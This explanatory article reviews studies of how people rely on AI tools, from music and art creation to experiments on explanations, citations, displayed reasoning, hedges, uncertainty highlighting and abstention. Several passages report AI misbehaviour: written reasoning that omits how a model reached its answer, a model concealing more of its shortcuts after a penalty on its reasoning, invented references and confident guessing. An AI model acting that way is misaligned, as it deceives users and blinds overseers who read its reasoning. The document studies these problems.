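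Finding no match doesn't show whether a picture or song is free to use either. That also depends on the law and the tool's terms, which users can't learn from the picture or song itself. Several producers whom Ronchini and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer rules. One called for strict regulation of copyright and training data, and others wanted companies to pay the artists whose work trains the models. Early research on audio generators gave users little help with such questions. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the previous five years. Only 16 discussed any possible harm, such as copyright infringement, while about 65% mentioned benefits.

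### Artists who keep control

Many musicians use AI without having it generate the whole song. Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, collected 337 works in which artists had used AI. Only a few of the 212 singles and 41 albums used it to generate complete songs. Artists more often used it for a part, such as a bass line, a drum pattern or a synthetic voice, and then decided what to do with the result. Some also trained models on their own material. The duo Emptyset used its existing work and ten hours of improvised recordings made with wood, metal and drum skins. A model trained this way is unlikely to produce the same sounds that other musicians get from AI.

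Other artists deliberately give up control. In 2019, the group Dadabots started an endless livestream of AI-generated death metal. Nobody picks out the good parts, but the unfiltered output is the point of the work, so this isn't overreliance.

Pons and colleagues work at Stability AI, which develops generative models. They left out people who make AI music casually for entertainment. Those people mostly generate whole songs. The collection is therefore good evidence that artists can keep control, but not that most users do.

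Beginners may not make a song at all without relying heavily on AI. Every team in the student course released three tracks, and one student doubted they would ever have made a song without AI. Some of the work was still hard, and one student spent four to five hours just editing chords. By the end of the course, students often planned to rely more on themselves and less on AI next time. Their early reliance may have been a reasonable way to start, if it taught them enough to do more themselves.

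It is less clear how much people learn this way. In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), 35 design students looked for ideas with and without ChatGPT, which they used as a text tool. ChatGPT made the work faster and more convenient, but students were less mentally engaged and may have lost some creative confidence. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, by contrast, people new to AI design tools did better on a brainstorming test after designing with AI than after designing without it, listing an average of 14.3 uses for everyday objects instead of 12.5. People who had used such tools before showed no clear difference. Only 12 participants were new to the tools, and a test taken minutes later can't show whether anyone became a better designer.

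### People who refuse the tools

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed 17 digital painters in China for five years. They first resisted AI image generators, then adopted them for practical reasons, and later reconsidered how they wanted to use them. Peers influenced the painters, whose ethical concerns persisted throughout.

Refusing a tool counts as underreliance only if its output would have been good enough for what the person wants. A painter may know exactly how good the tool is and still refuse it because she enjoys painting, or because she objects to companies training models on other artists' work without paying those artists. More accurate information about the tool's quality wouldn't change her mind, and her decision doesn't need correcting.

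Suppose an illustrator tried a generator once, got a hand with six fingers and never used one again. She spends an hour on each picture removing clutter from the background, a job she dislikes, and a current tool could do it to her satisfaction in five minutes. Over 100 pictures, she loses about 92 hours because her opinion of generators is out of date.

It can be hard to tell whether people who reject AI output are underrelying on it or have good reason to reject it. When Fu and colleagues asked participants to pick their best ad, 19 of the 36 chose one they had made without AI. Raters found the ads made with AI more creative but didn't expect them to perform any better. Choosing an ad made without AI might therefore be underreliance if the participant wanted a creative ad, but someone who wanted an effective ad had no clear reason to prefer the AI version.

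## Do explanations and links to sources help people spot errors?

Chatbots rarely give an answer on its own. If someone asks whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, the reply usually contains a yes or no, some supporting details and, in many products, links to web pages. Products that provide links include ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). Some assistants also show reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of this text, while DeepSeek R1 gives access to all of it (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

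All of this gives users something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

### Why an answer is right and how the model reached it

An explanation can give reasons why an answer is right, or it can describe how the model arrived at it. Chatbots mostly give the first kind, which is easy to mistake for the second. To prepare their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to a question was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph each time. Its explanation for the incorrect answer can't describe how it got there, because the researchers had supplied the answer.

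Links can be just as detached from the answer. For the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT wrote an answer, and the researchers then searched Google for pages relevant to it and attached them as citations. Some products instead search before they write, so the pages they link to may have shaped the answer.

Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people, and nine of them thought ChatGPT's responses showed, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached its answer. Some gave the step-by-step layout of its math solutions as a reason, and others pointed to its sources. A few who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea. One said the model had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

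A user who only wants to know about rainwater can check the supporting facts without knowing where they came from. But a tidy explanation does harm when it leads her to assume that the model worked carefully, so she doesn't check the facts.

### Sixteen people thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each participant described their thoughts while answering three questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

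ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and people agreed with it in 9 of those. It gave no answer in the remaining attempt. The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up messages, such as a request for sources or a claim that ChatGPT was wrong. They changed their answer in 3 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8, so the extra conversation more often made people surer of their answer than led them to change it.

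Sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, there were 11 cases where people reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of them they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. A participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources and noticed the mistake.

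With so few people, these counts could only suggest what to test next.

### Explanations and sources tested separately

Kim and colleagues preregistered their main experiment, which had 308 participants. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from "Theta", an invented AI system. There were four types of response: an answer alone, an answer with an explanation, an answer with three links, and an answer with both. Every participant saw each type once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

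| Theta's response | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6.2-point rise wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). The evidence that sources reduce overreliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce underreliance.

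People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer on its own, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. When Theta explained its answer, people rated the justification at about 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources also raised people's confidence, even when Theta was wrong (from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7), although fewer people accepted its wrong answers when it gave sources.

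The best design depends on how often the tool is right. The table below shows the share of questions people would get right if they behaved as they did in the experiment. The first column uses Theta's actual accuracy, and the second is for a hypothetical tool that is right more often.

| Response | Tool right 50% of the time | Tool right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 62.7% |
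| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources alone work best with the poor tool, but with the good tool, adding an explanation helps because people reject fewer right answers. Explanations alone work better than sources alone once the tool is right about 75% of the time. But someone who accepted every answer from the good tool would get 90% right, more than with any of the four designs. People would probably reject fewer answers if they knew the tool was that good, so the second column is only a rough guide.

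### Most people did not open the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. Overall, participants opened a source for about a quarter of the responses that included sources. In the think-aloud study the figure was 64%, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who saw sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who saw no sources. More careful people probably click more, which may explain part of the gap. Even people who clicked gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

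People took about two minutes to answer when they opened a source and one minute when they didn't. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same regardless of their answers, so participants had little reason to spend the extra minute. Someone with a medical question of their own has more reason to open a source.

In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish three things that studies often treat as one: whether users suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether the result changes what they do. A link makes an answer easier to check, but it doesn't make users suspicious or guarantee that they find the relevant line on a long page. They suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

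### A link as a check and as a badge

A link can help people find an error if they open it, but it can also make an answer seem more credible to people who never do. Kim's experiment can't fully separate these effects because all its links led to relevant pages. Comparing good links with useless ones is a better test, because if both raise trust equally, people must be responding to the presence of a link rather than the page it leads to.

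Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some answers came with reference links, which the researchers randomly made either valid or invalid (broken or invented). Links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them with a friend. It made no difference whether the links were valid. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree.

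Participants with links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so the links did encourage some checking. The checking just didn't lead people to trust answers with bad links any less on average. (Google's own description of how its AI search works, which other participants saw, had no effect on average trust.)

Ding and colleagues found that trust depended somewhat on the quality of the citations. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants saw random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. After adjusting for factors such as age and education, valid citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, roughly a third as much.

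People checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, where checking meant moving the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This is consistent with citations raising trust only until someone looks at them. But people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, so checking may not have caused the lower trust. Seeing a random citation also didn't lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

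The two experiments may have had different results because they used different kinds of bad links. Readers can see at a glance that a web address about football doesn't belong under an answer about taxes, but they would have to open an invented address about taxes to notice the problem. Language models that invent references tend to produce plausible ones, like the fake studies in the Deloitte report.

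People also tend to prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in about 12,000 votes they collected from people who asked their own questions and compared two answers from AI systems with web search. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The link with people's votes was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one with a typical lead in either kind of citation would get about 57% of the votes. These are correlations, so something else about answers with many citations may have attracted the votes.

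Researchers comparing answers about scientific literature were more discerning about citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of the same comparisons, made by 102 researchers who could open the sources. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a set of 169 comparisons, people with or studying for PhDs also marked answers down when the citation numbers in the text didn't match the reference list.

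The researchers' expertise may explain the contrast with Search Arena, but they were also there to evaluate answers, whereas most people with a question just want an answer.

The difference also matters for other users, because developers use such votes to train models. Votes from people who favor any answer with citations could teach a model to add links whether or not they support the text. Links would then be less useful for spotting errors but would still make answers look trustworthy.

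None of these studies measured how many more wrong answers people accept because of fake links. Li and Aral measured trust, as did Ding and colleagues, and the other studies measured preferences. Fake links probably increase overreliance, but the direct evidence on accepting wrong answers comes from studies with working links.

### Answers that contradict themselves or each other

A contradiction within an answer is a sign of error that users can notice without checking another source. In the Brazil question, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

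In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, about 73% when there was no explanation, and still 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation added.

Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, which arose by chance. The other two concerned the water content of skin and lungs and which mammals lay eggs. People may have doubted those three answers more for other reasons, such as vaguely remembering a fact about echidnas. A better test would compare how people respond to the same wrong answer with and without a contradiction in its explanation. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people doubt right answers.

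People's expectations of the tool may also affect how they respond to contradictions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a follow-up study with 604 people in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Those who had watched a short video presenting language models as machines relied less on logically inconsistent responses.

Contradictions between answers are harder to see, because most chatbots show one answer at a time. Some people in the think-aloud study found them by asking again. When ChatGPT changed the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, one participant checked the details over three more rounds and got the question right. Other participants became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated the same answer.

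A repeated answer deserves only some of that confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It always gets the same 70 right and the same 10 wrong, and it guesses at random on the other 20. Its first answers will contain 20 errors on average. If the user asks every question twice, the model will change its answer to about 10 of them, including about 5 that it first got wrong. It will repeat the other 15 or so errors, which will then look confirmed. Asking five times would expose most of the guesses, but the model would still give the same 10 wrong answers however often the user asked.

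An interface can also show several answers at once, like the multiple drafts in Google's Bard. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that this had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people thought the system was. In interviews, though, participants described comparing the answers as a way to check them, which is useful when a question is rare or complex. Some took disagreement between answers to mean that the model had broad knowledge, and they welcomed it more for questions that asked for advice. That makes sense when someone wants ideas for a career change, but if the answers give different dates for the same event, a user who sees this as broad knowledge will miss that at least one date is wrong.

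### Displayed reasoning

A model's written reasoning can look like a full record of its work even when it leaves things out. Palod and colleagues cite research, including Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), in which a model's written reasoning did not always match how it reached its answer. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

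Reading the reasoning could still benefit users if it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow the text but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, half wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people.

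| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's summary, reasoning makes people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct. The paper's figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the full reasoning, which led people to accept more right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted. People shown arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. Showing both sides deserves a larger test before designers adopt it.

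People's ratings of the explanations didn't reflect how well the explanations helped them judge answers. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5%, although they judged slightly more answers correctly with the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning may be a useful sign that an answer is wrong, and a neat summary could hide it.

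Readers also miss some kinds of error more than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-written reasoning about moral situations, each presented as a picture with a short text. They showed one example to each of 800 people and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details but only 39.4% of missing steps. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the examples without errors, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses.

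Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced without planted errors. Readers can point to a contradiction in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Asking participants about errors put them on alert, so people reading a model's reasoning in ordinary use may well catch fewer errors.

People who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 that people gave after sound reasoning, while those who noticed the error rated their trust at 1.99. So the difficulty is getting people to notice flaws, since they do trust the system less when they see one.

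Laying out an explanation differently may help people spot errors in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in step-by-step solutions to math problems. They detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps. They were also faster with the diagram, taking 57.9 seconds instead of 64.7. As with the highlighted paths in the maze experiments, people caught more errors when each step took less work to check. A diagram would probably help less if a step were missing or the problem were too hard for the reader to follow.

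## Do warnings, signs of uncertainty and declining to answer help?

Explanations and links give users something to check, while warnings and signs of uncertainty only suggest how likely an answer is to be wrong. A standing notice that AI makes mistakes applies to every answer, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" to one answer, and colored marks to particular words. A system can also decline to respond, which leaves the user with no answer to accept.

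Features meant to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on many kinds of feature. Appropriate reliance improved in seven and got worse in five, while six showed no explicit effect.

### Standing warnings

Most chatbots carry a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". These notices are easy to add, but according to Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the features they reviewed. In one study, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the notice as without it. More specific information looked more promising. In another study, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three areas.

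The best result for a general warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment with 400 people. They answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. After answering each question alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which was good or bad at random, and answered again. Some people saw the advice as the model wrote it, and others saw it with one of three changes:

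- a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information
- highlighting on the words the model was least sure of
- an implicit answer, where the advice argued for an answer without stating it

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when their own first answer was different.

| Advice shown | Switched to good advice | Switched to bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 66% | 56% |
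| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

With the disclaimer, people followed good advice 1.62 times as often as bad advice, compared with 1.17 times when the advice had no added feature. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly. Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject more bad advice. They also seem to have made people reject more good advice, though the increase for good advice could be chance. None of the three features significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

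The evidence that the disclaimer helped is weak. The study tested three features on two tasks, and if those six comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is about 26%. People also saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes, and the researchers warn that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

No feature significantly changed how many logic questions people got right, because someone who rejects bad advice may still not know the right answer. People solved 36.0% of the questions alone and 46.1% with the AI's advice. They would have solved 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it.

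People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made the right choice. On the logic questions, it rose more after they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they chose well. Within individual groups, this difference was statistically significant only for highlighting. The disclaimer did better, because people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than people who followed good advice.

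A longer warning can lower trust without making people more certain about when to rely on a tool. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either the usual short notice or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards described general risks, and others risks to people looking for health information. Some also explained how the models' workings cause these risks.

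People who saw the cards trusted language models less for health information, by a little under half a standard deviation, and the health-specific cards lowered trust further. On average, though, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who took less enjoyment in hard thinking.

The cards may have corrected some misplaced trust. Among people who saw only the short notice, those who understood language models least trusted them most, and the cards narrowed this gap. But Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their results don't show whether the cards would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, or also to reject more right ones.

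### Hedged wording

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." can show people which answers to check. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions.

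One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
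|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

(People without AI never saw its answers, so 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any. But even people who saw first-person hedges answered no more questions correctly than people without AI. Nearly everyone without AI searched the web, while people with AI searched much less often. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, which could be a drawback for a tool that people already use too little.

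An exploratory analysis separated the answers with hedges from those without. The table below shows how many questions people got right.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge got 33.0% of answers right. The first-person group got 43.6% right even when the AI's wrong answer had no hedge, perhaps because seeing "I'm not sure" on other answers made them warier of the whole system. The impersonal group got 32.8% right on unhedged wrong answers, so impersonal hedges may have affected only the answers they were attached to.

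If so, where a system puts its hedges matters more for impersonal hedges than for first-person ones. Suppose people behaved as they did in the experiment, and the system was still wrong half the time. If it put impersonal hedges on all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, people would get about 71% of the questions right. If it put them on all of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, people would get 58%. For first-person hedges, the figures would be 72% and 66%. People might also pay more attention to hedges if they learned that the hedges were accurate.

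Language models by themselves aren't very good at expressing doubt where it's warranted. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly.

The exact wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". The figure was 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular certainty. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so chance could easily explain the gap between 52% and 68%, but not the gap between 4% and 88%.

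By contrast, people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues still agreed with 73.4% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. The rest of each answer was detailed and fluent and included links, which may have outweighed the hedge.

Users also need to understand why a system hedges. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble answering that particular question, which is a good reason to check the answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, which aren't good reasons to check. Microsoft gives designers first-person hedges as an example but advises them to test the wording with their own users.

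### Confidence labels and percentages

An interface can also show the system's confidence as a label, such as "high confidence", or as a percentage. People don't agree on what a percentage means, even though it looks more precise than a hedge. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

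Readers could interpret a confidence score of "80%" on a ten-sentence answer in different ways. One might think there is a one-in-five chance that the main claim is wrong, and look it up. Another might think that two sentences are wrong and look for them, though there may be none. A third might think that eight sentences came from the source and see no reason to check those. One person in the interviews took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

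Warren and colleagues tested labels, percentages and other signs of confidence, as well as sources, on 5,151 people. Each sign appeared with a right or wrong answer about gardening, math or medicine. The signs slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In everyday use, people often don't find out, so the first impression may last longer. People were skeptical of the medical answers whichever sign they saw.

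The experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people acted on fewer wrong answers. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they checked answers at least sometimes. They mainly looked for information elsewhere or inspected sources, and relied less on the AI's stated confidence.

### Highlighting uncertain words

A long answer may be correct except for one date or dosage, and a single confidence score doesn't show where the error is. *Uncertainty highlighting* marks the parts of an output where the model's uncertainty is highest. Designers often base it on the probabilities a language model calculates as it generates text.

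A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token it could write next a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all possible tokens

Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "This drug can cause" and has only three options. It gives "drowsiness" and "sleepiness" a score of 2 each and "nausea" a score of 0. These scores convert to probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 6%.

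Some words consist of several tokens. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, combined their probabilities by averaging the logarithms:

word uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability of the word's tokens)

If the word "uncertainty" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 90% and 95%, its uncertainty score is about 25%. The interface colors words with higher scores more strongly. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* used pink for tokens with a probability below about 61% and red for tokens below about 37%.

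By that rule, "drowsiness" would be pink in the example, although the probability is split only between two words for the same thing. A low probability may just mean there are several good ways to continue. A high probability can also mislead, because a model that has learned a common misconception may give the wrong word a probability of 97%, and the interface will leave that word unmarked. Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write a word, but the user wants to know how likely the statement is to be true.

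The same problem arises in code, where a model may give similar probabilities to "total" and "sum" as a variable name because either would work. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlighting based on token probabilities with highlighting of the parts that programmers were likely to edit. According to Warren and colleagues, programmers finished their tasks faster when the likely edits were highlighted, and they preferred this kind of highlighting. It is closer to what programmers need to know, though they also edit code that works, for instance to make it easier to read.

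Experiments with highlighting based on token probabilities have been less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no signs of uncertainty, one saw highlighted words, one saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and one saw a score for each step of the reasoning.

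People who saw words highlighted to show uncertainty agreed with the AI more often (73.0%) than people who saw no signs of uncertainty (67.4%). They accepted more right answers (88.6% compared with 82.7%) but also more wrong ones (57.3% compared with 51.7%), so accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The highlighting may have increased agreement because the unmarked words looked as if they had been checked.

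Highlighting had the opposite effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, where people followed less of both the good and the bad advice. They had already committed to their own answers, and the colored words may have given them a reason to keep those answers. People who see the AI's answer first may use the colors as a guide to reading it. This explanation needs testing, because the two experiments also used different tasks and designs. In both, highlighting changed how much people relied on the AI but didn't clearly help them tell good answers from bad.

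When people saw scores for each step of the reasoning, they opened links for an estimated 32% of the questions instead of 56% and searched the web less, though the scores didn't make them agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. That would save time if the scores were accurate, but they were the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, and models are often overconfident. None of the three displays improved accuracy.

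### Leaving the answer unstated

The implicit answers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* gave the model's reasoning but made people work out the conclusion. For a logic question, the advice supported one option without naming it. For a question about a jar, it gave the calculation but left the last step to the reader.

Leaving out the last step of the advice made people use it less, whether or not it was good. With ordinary advice about the jars, people moved their estimate at least slightly toward good advice in 91% of cases and toward bad advice in 85%. With the last step missing, the figures fell to 67% and 57%, and people spent much longer on the advice. The researchers suggest that some people decided the missing sum wasn't worth the effort and kept their own guess.

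A student may learn something by finishing the calculation, but someone who only needs a number may discard a good estimate to avoid doing the multiplication.

### Declining to answer

Researchers call it *abstention* when a system declines to answer. Abstention removes the risk of accepting a wrong answer to that question, but it may also change how people treat the answers they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. People made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their mind.

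One group got AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers then compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw themselves as expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

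Abstention increased acceptance of advice among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. It tended to lower acceptance among everyone else, although that drop could be due to chance. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.016). People's actual accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how they responded to abstention.

The researchers told people that the AI would give advice when it was likely to be useful, but they chose the skipped decisions at random. All the advice was sound in both groups, so any change in acceptance was a reaction to the AI sometimes giving no advice, not to better advice. The experiment can't show whether abstention protects people from errors, because there was no bad advice to accept.

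Abstention seems to have kept confident people from losing interest in the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where these people had first picked a poor option. Before the AI first abstained, people accepted its advice about equally often in the group with abstention (60.6%) and the group without it (56.7%). Afterwards, the acceptance rates were 67.2% with abstention and 41.4% without.

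The researchers think that confident people tire of comparing every recommendation with their own judgment. These people reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 out of 5 instead of 2.64). But in the researchers' analysis, lower effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

Another possibility is that the constant advice annoyed people. On two decisions, people who always got advice saw a recommendation for the other good option, even if they had already chosen well. However, confident people who had seen the AI disagree with them more often did not accept less advice later.

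A real system would try to decline the questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but declines 25, of which it would have got only 5 right. It then gives 75 answers, and 65 of them (87%) are correct. A user who accepts all 75 and gets 10 of the declined questions right herself ends up with 75 correct answers instead of 70. A beginner who gets only 3 of those right ends up with 68, slightly fewer than if the model had answered everything, but she knows which 25 answers to doubt.

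### Some models guess far more than others

An interface can't show that a model has declined if the model always answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses "hallucination rate" to mean how often a model guesses on factual questions that it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, set to maximum effort, in the firm's AA-Omniscience test. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

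These rates leave out every question the model answers correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 5 would give about 3 wrong answers. So would a model that answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 80.

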